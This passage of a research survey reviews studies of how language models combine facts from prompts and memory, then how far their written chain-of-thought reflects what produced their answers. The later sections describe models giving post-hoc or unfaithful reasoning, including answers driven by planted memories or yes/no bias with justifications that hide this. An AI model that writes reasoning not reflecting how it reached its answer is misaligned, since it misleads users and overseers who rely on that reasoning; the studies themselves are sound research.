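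Talmor and colleagues had looked for such leaks by replacing the subject of the hypothesis with nonsense words, which reduced accuracy to 55.6 per cent. This shows how little their trained model could do without the subject. Foroutan and colleagues trained a new model on partial items, which is a stricter check because it shows how much information a model could exploit.

Foroutan and colleagues negated half of the hypotheses and reversed their answers so that the text alone no longer predicted the answer. On the revised English items with category facts withheld, a multilingual version of BERT scored 81 per cent. Its accuracy fell to about 51 per cent when they replaced the subject with a random one, so it was using the subject. When all the facts were stated, accuracy was still 83 per cent after the same swap, which means that the model often answered as if the subject had not changed.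 The condition with a missing fact is therefore the more trustworthy test of reasoning, although the complete items look cleaner.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested consistency in both directions, using claims from the same dataset without the surrounding text. If a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain, so a model that denies that a viper has a brain should also deny that it is a vertebrate. A smaller RoBERTa got 85.6 per cent of the implied claims right when it was right about the first claim, but its answers were consistent with the reverse inference only 16.5 per cent of the time. That is a poor result for a systematic reasoner, although the prompt did not state that vertebrates have brains. A model that doesn't hold this rule can accept the first claim and deny the second without contradicting itself. *Evaluating Language Model Character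 Traits* (2024) avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the model accepts both A and "A implies B".

### What newer models do

No published study appears to have run the full design, with all three conditions and a belief check, on the strongest models of 2026. Several studies have run parts of it on models released between 2023 and 2025.

In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested whether a model's answer depends on category membership or similarity. They asked four open models, without any special training, questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. The rest were unrelated by category, but half of those were chosen to be similar, such as birds and bees. The models gave the answer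 that category membership requires in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

Similarity also correlated with the model's probability of answering yes, at between 0.59 and 0.68 when similarity was measured from people's judgments of objects. Some correlation is inevitable, because members of a class tend to resemble it more than non-members do. But even among members alone, and among non-members alone, the models were more likely to answer yes for more similar pairs, which would not happen if they were only applying the rule. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who extend a property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins.

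Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, came closer to the three-condition design. They first tested each model on a set of facts and kept only those it got right. They then wrote questions that required one of those facts and a new one. For example, if the text states that Z-man was born on Earth, what shape is the planet he was born on? All six models did well when the prompt contained both facts and much worse when they had to supply one from memory.

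The questions included "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often four of the models chose it on a set of biology questions about made-up species.

| Model | No facts given (%) | New fact only (%) | New fact, plus a warning that it is not enough (%) | Both facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 65.8 | 46.1 | 35.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 59.9 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.9 | 62.7 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
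| Qwen 2 7B | 40.3 | 81.3 | 73.6 | 28.6 |

Three of these models chose "unknown" more often after receiving a useful fact. They seem to have treated the text as complete, much as RoBERTa did before its training included items with missing facts. The ordinary instruction already asked them to use their own knowledge, but the warning more than halved the rate of "unknown" answers for GPT-4o and Llama. Part of the problem was therefore that the models did not look beyond the text for a fact they had. A true-or-false format would have hidden this because it has no "unknown" option.

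Combining a stated fact with a remembered one is even harder when the stated fact contradicts what the model knows. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models a causal claim and asked a yes-or-no question that also required a link from memory. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking scored at least 90 per cent when the claim matched what they knew. Without fine-tuning, accuracy was 60 to 75 per cent when the claim was new and near 50 per cent when it contradicted what they knew.

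Those low scores may overstate the difficulty. In one example, the prompt states that heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, and the question is whether rain improves his health. A reader could reasonably answer no, because a chain of causes is weaker than logical entailment. The experiment also had no condition in which the prompt stated the fact the model had to recall, so it can't separate failures of memory from disagreement with the intended answer.

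Yamin and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on invented facts. When they fine-tuned these networks to combine a stated change with stored facts, the networks first learned to repeat whatever name the changed fact contained. They never learned to ignore irrelevant changes reliably. Including such questions from the start of training brought accuracy close to 100 per cent, so the architecture doesn't prevent this kind of reasoning. Tests that leave out a fact should include irrelevant premises to expose models that copy from the prompt.

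### Rules that hold only some of the time

A prompt can also state a rule without stating how reliable it is. Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *RULEBERT*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on rules such as "people with a child in common are married", which has a confidence of 0.7. They took the rules from a database derived from Wikipedia, where only 11 per cent of some 7,000 rules have a confidence above 95 per cent. The prompt supplied the facts, and a formal reasoner calculated the probability w that the conclusion was true. If p is the model's own probability, the training procedure minimises

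−[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

This loss is smallest when p = w, so the model learns to give the reasoner's probability instead of a confident yes or no. Across 16 rules, with a separate model for each, the model's probability was within 0.1 of the target in 60 to 99 per cent of cases. With ordinary true-or-false training, it was that close in 22 to 49 per cent.

The sample prompt in the study states the rule in words but omits its confidence, meaning how reliable the rule is. A model trained on one rule could learn that confidence from the training targets. It would then take the rule from the prompt and the confidence from its weights. Saeed and colleagues also trained a model on 20 rules and tested it on ten others, where it judged 76 to 94 per cent of the hypotheses correctly. Those scores measure only whether the verdict was right, so they don't show that the model could estimate how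 reliable an unfamiliar rule is.

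## Testing inference when every fact is in the model's weights

A question can leave out every fact it depends on. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, use the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The question gives neither the year nor the host, but a model can work out the answer from two facts it may have learned in training:

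- Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984.
- The United States hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics.

Most papers call this a two-hop question, and each fact is a hop, or step. The year 1984 is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item that links the two facts. If r₁ takes a person to her year of birth and r₂ takes a year to the host of its Summer Games, then

r₂(r₁(Johansson)) = r₂(1984) = United States

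A model could also give the right answer without using the year. Johansson is American, so a lot of text about her mentions the United States. The country has also hosted the Games several times, so it is a reasonable guess for any year.

### Running the test

The experimenter first asks for each fact separately and keeps the two-step question only if the model gets both right. Otherwise a wrong answer might just mean that the model doesn't know one of the facts.

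These checks have to test each fact in the direction that the combined question uses. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when a question gives B and asks for A. For example, it may be able to name an actor's mother but not the actor when given the mother's name.

The experimenter then asks the combined question without letting the model write any steps, since a written "1984" would act as a stated premise. Many current models write out their reasoning by default. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff prevent this with special prompts and restrictions on the output format.

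Finally, the experimenter removes questions that a model could answer without the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues exclude any question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, such as the one about Johansson. Such co-occurrence is hard to check when a company keeps its training data secret. An easier filter is to drop a question if a public database of facts links the first entity directly to the answer, but this misses pairs that often appear together in text without such a link.

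Press and colleagues gave the usual measure its name, the compositionality gap:

gap = (questions with every single fact right but the combined answer wrong) / (questions with every single fact right)

The table gives this gap for two models. The gap is calculated from counts in *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) for MQuAKE, a dataset whose questions each chain two to four facts.

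| Model | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights, 2021 | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights, 2024 | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Llama 3 thus failed 41 per cent of the two-step questions for which it knew both facts. It may not have inferred all the answers to the other 59 per cent, because a lucky guess or a shortcut also counts as a success in calculating the gap. The filter therefore matters more for interpreting right answers than wrong ones.

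### Learning rules from training facts

An experimenter who creates all the training text knows exactly which facts a model was trained on. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT from scratch on short facts about made-up entities. They made a separate training set for each of six rules, with many examples of the rule being applied. They left out some conclusions whose premises were in the training set, then tested whether the model could supply the missing conclusions.

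| Rule | Example | Withheld conclusions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If Barack married Michelle, Michelle married Barack | 98.40 |
| Equivalence | If a bird can fly, a bird is able to fly | 98.28 |
| Inversion | If John loves soccer, soccer thrills John | 87.21 |
| Implication | If a dog is a mammal, a dog has hair | 80.53 |
| Negation | If Jupiter is big, Jupiter is not small | 20.54 |
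| Composition | If leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

Composition is the only one of the six rules that needs two facts. BERT reproduced 99.98 per cent of the training facts but almost never applied composition to new cases. It learned to do so when Kassner and colleagues added more facts that gave the entities a richer context.

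The high score for symmetry is misleading, because BERT had come to treat every relation as symmetric, even those for which the training facts were random. When Kassner and colleagues added relations that were clearly one-way, BERT recognised only 14.85 per cent of the new one-way facts as one-way. This error is almost the opposite of the reversal curse, in which models fail to reverse a fact when they should.

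In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues found that a small network can learn to combine facts if it keeps training long after it has memorised its training examples. Accuracy on new combinations rose only then, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Venuto and Venuto (2026) write in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* that these networks could combine facts that had each appeared in some other two-step training example, but not facts that had appeared only on their own.

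### Does the network find the bridge first?

Wang and colleagues also examined the insides of their networks and found that the lower layers identified the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to produce the answer. Many researchers suspect that large language models work the same way, resolving each step in later layers than the previous step.

This would explain why a model can know both facts and still fail. Each word passes through the layers only once, so if the bridge entity appears late, few layers remain for the second step. Venuto and Venuto summarise two findings consistent with this. Yang and colleagues found that signs of the first step become clearer in larger models, while the second step hardly improves. Biran and colleagues took hidden states from later layers and put them back into earlier ones, which gave the second step more layers to run in. This corrected up to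 66 per cent of the wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on longer questions with a method called Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words:

1. Run the model on the question, and copy the hidden state at one word and one layer.
2. Run the model on a different prompt that contains a placeholder word.
3. Replace the placeholder's hidden state with the copied one, and let the model continue writing.
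4. Check whether the text it writes names the bridge entity, the answer or another entity in the chain.

Repeating this at every layer shows the earliest layer at which each entity can be read. The method needs no training, unlike a probe, whose classifier might learn the answer by itself.

They applied it to questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 had answered correctly. If the steps happen in successive layers, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. The table gives average layer numbers for the bridge entities, read at the end of the name that the question starts from, and for the final answer, read at the last word of the question. These averages are not filtered for noisy output.

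| Model | Facts in chain | First bridge entity | Second bridge entity | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | – | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 3.59 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 4.61 | – | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 4.08 | 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 5.61 | 5.59 | 4.24 |

On two-step questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the final answer, as expected. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer becomes readable at layer 4.24 on average, before either bridge entity in the table. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They report that it held for Llama 3 under every filter they tried, and that it becomes more common as chains get longer.

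The evidence is weaker for GPT-J. On its four-step questions, the final answer comes about four layers after the first bridge entity, but that average covers only 42 questions. So the successive-layer account remains consistent with the results for two-step questions in both models, and the clearest evidence against it comes from four-step questions in one model with 8 billion weights.

Patchscopes also has a weakness, because its output may name an entity that the original run had not yet retrieved. After the experimenter inserts the copied state, the model processes it through further layers before writing anything, and those layers may retrieve facts associated with the state.

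### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues propose that a model's early layers recall many facts loosely related to the words in the question, rather than following the chain one link at a time. This recall happens at several word positions at once, so a fact from the end of the chain can appear before the model has identified the bridge entity. Deeper layers then use attention to select the recalled facts that fit the question. On this account, the successive steps that other researchers observed are the most common pattern of recall, not a fixed procedure.

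Information that can be read from the hidden states may play no part in the answer, so they also disrupted those states at different positions and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. They conclude that early recall of the final answer influences what the model chooses, somewhat like an intuition. The effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer chains.

The account also suggests why a model can fail even when every fact it needs is in its weights. The model may retrieve a fact easily when asked for it directly but fail to retrieve it in the middle of a long question, or its later layers may select the wrong fact.

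But if an answer becomes readable early because the model associates it with the first entity, it is hard to distinguish from a shortcut. "United States" might become readable near Johansson's name for this reason, even if the model made no use of 1984. Repeating the measurements on questions that pass Yang and colleagues' filter would be useful. If the inversion disappeared, it would be mostly a result of entities occurring together in training text.

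### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Several studies from 2026 trained small networks from scratch to find out what stops them from combining facts they have learned. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an 8-layer network and facts made of arbitrary symbols. They trained the network on every fact individually and on two-step examples that used some of the facts, then tested it on new combinations.

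| First fact had appeared in two-step examples | Second fact had appeared in two-step examples | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

So only the second fact needs to have appeared in a combination. The proposed explanation is where the network stores each fact. Suppose the network learns that Michelle was born in 1964, but only as a separate fact, never combined with another. The lower layers learn to find the year, and the upper layers only pass it on to the output. When the question is when Barack's wife was born, the lower layers have to find Michelle first, so the upper layers would have to look up her year of birth, which they have never learned to do for this fact.

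Their measurements support this. For single facts, a simple linear formula could predict the network's final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly, so the upper layers did little more than apply a linear transformation. The formula was much less accurate for two-step questions.

They then made the network run the same four layers twice, a design called a looped network. This makes a fact learned in the first pass available in the second, and the network generalised to all four kinds of combination.

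Venuto and Venuto got a similar result without changing the network. They also presented each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, which put the fact in the position of a second step. Accuracy on facts that had never appeared in combinations rose from near zero to perfect. This worked only if the facts that did appear in combinations were also shown in the new format and the two-step examples stayed in the training data.

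It is harder to say how widely these remedies work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested networks on questions whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. Neither a standard network nor a looped one could answer more than a few of them. They then built a looped network that feeds the bridge entity into the second pass as if it were an input word. Two of its three versions answered almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. Language models, however, train on every word of a text. When this network was trained that way, its accuracy rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts.

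Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a comparable test in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and a friend, and trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, on text about them. For some people, the text included statements that combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, while for the others it included only separate biographies.

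Karmim and colleagues added nine kinds of combined statement about one group of people, while a second group had only separate biographies. The model correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts, but only about 1 per cent of two-step questions about the second group. Neither adding any of the nine kinds of statement about the first group nor making the model six times larger improved its two-step answers about the second.

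For people whose combined facts had appeared in training, accuracy depended on how those facts were worded. It stayed at 2 per cent when the statements always named the friend, but rose to 54 per cent when they left the name out and to 76 per cent with a mixture of formats. However, the statements that helped may have contained the test answers, which the model could then have recalled whole. Three-step accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent throughout, as one would expect if the model had memorised pairs of people and facts instead of learning to combine them.

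Karmim and colleagues call exposure to combined statements a necessary condition, which seems too strong as a general claim because Venuto and Venuto's placeholder format worked for facts that had never appeared in a combination. The claim may still hold for ordinary training text, which has no placeholders.

### Adding new facts to a trained model

The same problem appears in larger models when researchers teach them new facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), by Balesni and colleagues, describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models could not use shortcuts from earlier training. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

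*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) offers an explanation based on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The models were fine-tuned on new facts, such as that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. They could repeat these facts 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but correctly answered only about 30 per cent of questions like who the head of state of that person's country is. With the original facts, they had correctly answered 51 to 54 per cent. Many of the wrong answers were the bridge entity, such as "Japan".

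Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" but doesn't change the hidden states that the second step uses. In one of the models, the hidden state for "that person's country" was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before fine-tuning, and in only 38 per cent afterwards. When Shi replaced this state with the model's hidden state for the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent, so the second step did work once it had the right input.

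Training the models to produce that hidden state themselves raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than their accuracy on the original facts. These correct answers are also better evidence of inference than the original ones, because text about a real person may mention the leader of their country, but no training text would connect the person with a newly assigned country. However, the method directly trains the hidden state that the second step needs, so it shows that these models can combine facts, not that they usually do.

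### When the premises are in the text

Badly stored facts can't explain every failure, because some models fail even when both facts are in the prompt. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, most of them on a trillion tokens of text. The test prompt lists three people's birth years, then links each of three other people to one of the first three, as in "Ben was born in the same year as Anna". The model must then give the birth year of one of the linked people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

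The best models, two transformers (the standard type of language model) with 8 billion weights, scored about 50 per cent. Every other model scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. When Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text among the statements, the best two lost most of their advantage. The same models were almost perfect at repeating a birth year that the text stated directly, so their difficulty was in following the link between statements.

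These were base models, which had been pre-trained but not trained further to follow instructions or reason. Allen-Zhu suggests adding simple two-step examples to the training text from early on, since the skill can be hard to teach later.

Much larger models easily combine two facts stated in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with up to 2.8 trillion weights, without letting them write any reasoning. They built questions from a public database, such as what year the director of *Jaws* was born, and kept a question only if the model knew every fact needed to answer it. In another version, the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 similar but misleading chains of facts.

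Detkov and colleagues report results for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. When the prompt stated two facts, all three models answered every question correctly. When they had to recall both facts from memory, they answered 37 to 64 per cent correctly. With four facts, they answered at most 12 per cent correctly from memory, while Kimi still answered 81 per cent correctly when the prompt stated all four. The difficulty of combining two facts cannot by itself explain so large a difference between prompt and memory. The scores from memory may be slightly too high, because the researchers screened for shortcuts with database links and not with training text.

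Success with facts in the prompt also depends on the task. The same three models could name a direct neighbour of a point in a random network at least 99 per cent of the time, but a point exactly two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. Finding a point two links away is harder than following a chain, because the model has to rule out points that are also direct neighbours.

The strongest closed models seem to perform well above these results. Ward and colleagues measured the length of task, in the time it would take a person, that a model can complete half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes across 43 sets of tasks, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's newer model at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the same tasks, with especially large gains on those that require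 several steps in sequence, including chains of look-ups. GPT-6 Astra can also answer some questions that chain four or five remembered facts. The time estimates cover many kinds of task, so they can't be converted into an accuracy on two-step factual questions. But they make it unsafe to assume that a failure found in a network with eight layers, or in a model with 8 billion weights, also occurs in the largest models.

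## Checking whether the reasoning or rule a model writes determines its answer

A model that can answer without writing any steps can also write steps it didn't need. Suppose a user asks whether a whale has a belly button, and the model writes "A whale is a mammal. Every mammal has a belly button. So a whale has a belly button." The derivation is valid and the answer is right. But the model may have reached "yes" from recall or plausibility before writing the first word, and then written the kind of text that usually comes before such an answer. Its training text contained many explanations, so it can write a good one for almost any conclusion.

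Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. It is separate from validity, because an invalid argument is faithful if the model reached its answer by making the mistake it wrote down.

Researchers call reasoning post hoc when the model had fixed its conclusion before writing the steps. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that writing the steps first doesn't make them the cause of the answer, and that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. A model might silently work out that a whale is a mammal, apply a rule about mammals, and only then write down those same two steps. Conversely, an answer may depend on the written text in a way no reader could see, for example because the extra words give the network more computation before it answers. Researchers therefore need to check both whether the answer depends on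 the text and whether the text describes the process correctly, but most tests check only the first.

### Cutting or corrupting the steps

The simplest test is to cut the reasoning off after each sentence and make the model answer at once. If the answer stops changing after the second sentence of ten, the other eight probably had no influence on it.

A cruder version compares the model's answer after full reasoning with its answer after none. Agreement between the two is an imperfect sign of unfaithfulness, according to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). The answers mostly agreed when the model had a strong prior belief, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when its belief was weak. The comparison therefore partly measures how sure the model was before reasoning.

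Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the influence of each step separately. They took problems with correct written steps, changed one step (such as "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32"), deleted everything after it, and recorded how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They measured that preference with logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token:

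LD = (highest score of a right answer − highest score of anything else) / S

S is the typical spread of the model's scores, which makes different models comparable. The loss caused by the change is then

NLDD = 100 × (LD with clean steps − LD with the changed step) / |LD with clean steps|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the loss is −50, which means the model became more confident in the right answer after reading a mistake. The table gives the average loss for three models on PrOntoQA (the logic problems with invented categories) and GSM8K (the school arithmetic questions).

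| Model | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 | 61.5 |

In arithmetic, all three models depended heavily on their written steps. On the logic problems, Gemma got 99 per cent right and did not need the steps. The prompt already contains every premise, so Gemma could presumably work from that. Ye and colleagues think the written steps interfered with an answer it had already computed.

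They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step whose corruption does the most damage and after which the influence of later steps drops. They put it at 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain. Their own results vary more widely, from step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek-Coder on arithmetic to step 16 of 16 for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on the logic problems, where no later steps remained to show a drop.

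The design also has a weakness, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge. Because they deleted everything after the changed step, a small loss at step 7 might mean either that the model ignored step 7 or that steps 1 to 6 were already enough to give the answer. Changing one step and keeping the rest would distinguish between these explanations.

### Setting written reasoning against memory

Corrupting the reasoning steps can show that an answer doesn't depend on them, but not what it depends on instead. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one possibility, that it depends on an answer stored in the model's weights. They changed the written reasoning and the stored answer separately, then changed both at once.

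Wang and colleagues tested open reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. Some were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate text written by that stronger model. The team classed the others, from the Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, as trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the attempts that end in a right answer more likely. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the team tested each model only on questions it had originally answered correctly.

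The researchers altered the reasoning by letting the model write its steps, adding a misleading sentence such as "A reliable expert suggests the answer is B", and having the model continue from there. The reasoning perturbation success rate (R-PSR) is the share of questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer.

To alter the model's memory, the researchers fine-tuned it to answer each question with the wrong option to which it had originally assigned the highest probability. The model then wrote new reasoning and answered. The retrieval perturbation success rate (T-PSR) is the share of questions on which it gave this wrong option.

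The planting worked. When the retrained models had to answer without any reasoning, they gave the planted answer to between 87.5 and 97.5 per cent of questions, depending on the subject, and their accuracy in other subjects hardly changed. (Wang and colleagues report identical percentages for reworded versions of the questions. Those can't all be right, since a sample of 50 questions can't produce a score of 92.5 per cent.)

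They then combined the two changes by adding the misleading sentence to the reasoning of a retrained model. In one condition the sentence and the planted memory supported the same wrong answer, and in the other they supported different ones. The table shows the results, as percentages, on 400 questions with free-form answers.

| Model | Sentence only (R-PSR) | Planted memory only (T-PSR) | Both, same answer | Different answers: follows sentence | Different answers: follows memory |
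|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 32.0 | 65.2 | 45.8 | 18.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 29.2 | 77.2 | 12.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2 | 9.5 | 43.1 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9 | 14.5 | 34.0 | 27.7 | 9.3 |

Both changes altered some answers in every model, and together they had more effect than either alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and memory both contribute to the answer. But the separate scores don't predict which one a model will follow when they conflict. R1-Qwen-7B followed the sentence more than twice as often as the memory when tested on each separately, but followed the memory more than four times as often as the sentence when the two conflicted.

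The T-PSR is the easier of the two rates to interpret. Models gave the planted answer nearly every time on multiple-choice questions when they had to answer immediately, but in at most a third of cases on free-form questions after writing out their reasoning. The comparison is rough because the question formats differ, but it suggests that the written steps often overrode the memory.

A high R-PSR shows that text inside the reasoning can change the answer, but not that the model follows its own argument, because the added sentence is an appeal to an expert rather than a step in the argument. A low R-PSR is more ambiguous. Wang and colleagues take it to mean that a model is confident in its reasoning, but a model whose answer didn't depend on its written reasoning would also get a low score.

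### Differences by subject, size and training

Both rates were lower in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. Wang and colleagues suggest that models calculate these answers instead of recalling them, and that reasoning the model can check step by step is harder to overturn. Both rates also fell as models got larger, up to the largest model tested, which had 32 billion weights.

Distilled models had higher rates than the models trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison is less reliable because the two groups come largely from different model families and differ in more than their last stage of training.

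When asked which employee right is now protected by "occupational health, safety and environmental regulations", R1-Llama-8B originally chose "healthy and safe working conditions". After training on the wrong answer, it described that option as a traditional concern and wrote a long argument for "work-life balance" instead.

Wang and colleagues call this post-hoc explanation. The post-hoc explanation rate (PER) is the share of all questions on which the model gives the planted answer and its written reasoning also reaches that answer. In the remaining cases counted in the T-PSR, the model's answer differs from the one its reasoning points to. The PER was much higher in distilled models and fell as model size increased.

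The name implies that the explanation came after the answer. The planted memory might instead have distorted the reasoning, which then led the model to the wrong answer, so the answer would still depend on the steps. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues stopped the model after each step and measured how strongly it favoured each option. In their examples where the model ended up giving the planted answer, it favoured that answer throughout. In those where it followed its reasoning instead, its preference for the planted answer started high and fell with each step.

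They also examined the attention heads in R1-Llama-8B, the units within each layer that carry information from one word to another. The activity of some heads, mostly in the middle layers, predicted whether the answer would come from memory. Copying the activity of the most predictive 5 per cent of heads from the original model into the retrained one restored the original answer 87.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.3 per cent for heads chosen at random.

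### Training a model to rely less on recall

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so a model that recalls an answer and invents the steps earns as much as one that works it out. Wang and colleagues used a common method in which the model makes a group of eight attempts at each problem. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and an attempt with no recognisable answer −0.5. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

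advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose, for illustration, that four attempts reason their way to the right answer, two recall it and two are wrong. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so all six right answers get an advantage of about 0.58. If the two attempts that relied on recall had failed, the average would be 0, the standard deviation would be 1, and the four reasoned answers would each get an advantage of 1. Successful recall is therefore rewarded and also weakens the reward for reasoning.

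Their remedy, Forgetting-Augmented Reinforcement Learning (FARL), adds a step after each round that makes the model less likely to produce the stored answer directly. They trained two distilled models on 1,353 mathematics and logic questions and compared FARL with ordinary reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning on the answers alone. The next table gives the results as percentages. The first two result columns come from the test in which the sentence and the memory point to different wrong answers.

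| Model and training | Follows sentence | Follows memory | Accuracy, maths and logic | Accuracy, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, original | 37.8 | 38.1 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 39.2 | 31.1 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.9 | 26.2 | 86.9 | 74.5 |
| FARL | 19.7 | 23.4 | 89.1 | 75.7 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, original | 76.2 | 5.9 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 73.5 | 7.3 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
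| Reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 23.1 | 93.2 | 71.2 |
| FARL | 29.5 | 20.1 | 92.4 | 72.4 |

For R1-Llama-8B, Wang and colleagues report gains over the original model of 22.8 per cent in mathematics and logic and 5.8 per cent elsewhere. These gains are relative, equal to 16.6 and 4.1 percentage points, and ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of them.

R1-Qwen-7B fits their account less well. FARL made it much less likely to follow the misleading sentence, but the share of answers that followed the planted memory rose from 5.9 to 20.1 per cent, whereas a method for suppressing recall should lower it. Ordinary reinforcement learning had raised that share even further. Combined, the two rates still fell by about 40 per cent.

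### Asking the same question backwards

All of these experiments interfere with the model or its text, so they can't show how often unfaithful reasoning occurs in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used only pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no.

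One pair of questions asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time incorrectly, in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example the paper prints, it justified this second answer by saying that "south of" means little for places on different continents, a standard it had not applied to the first question.

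Arcuschin and colleagues generated 4,834 pairs about matters such as geography and the release dates of films, and sampled ten responses to each question from 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same kind, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
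- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

The last two conditions matter because a model might fail one question of a pair for an unrelated reason. Together they pick out cases where a general preference for yes or no seems to have decided the answer, and the written reasoning justified that answer without mentioning the preference.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
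|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04 |

Models that write long reasoning had the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the two Claude Sonnet models without extended reasoning were about equally accurate but their rates differed fourfold.

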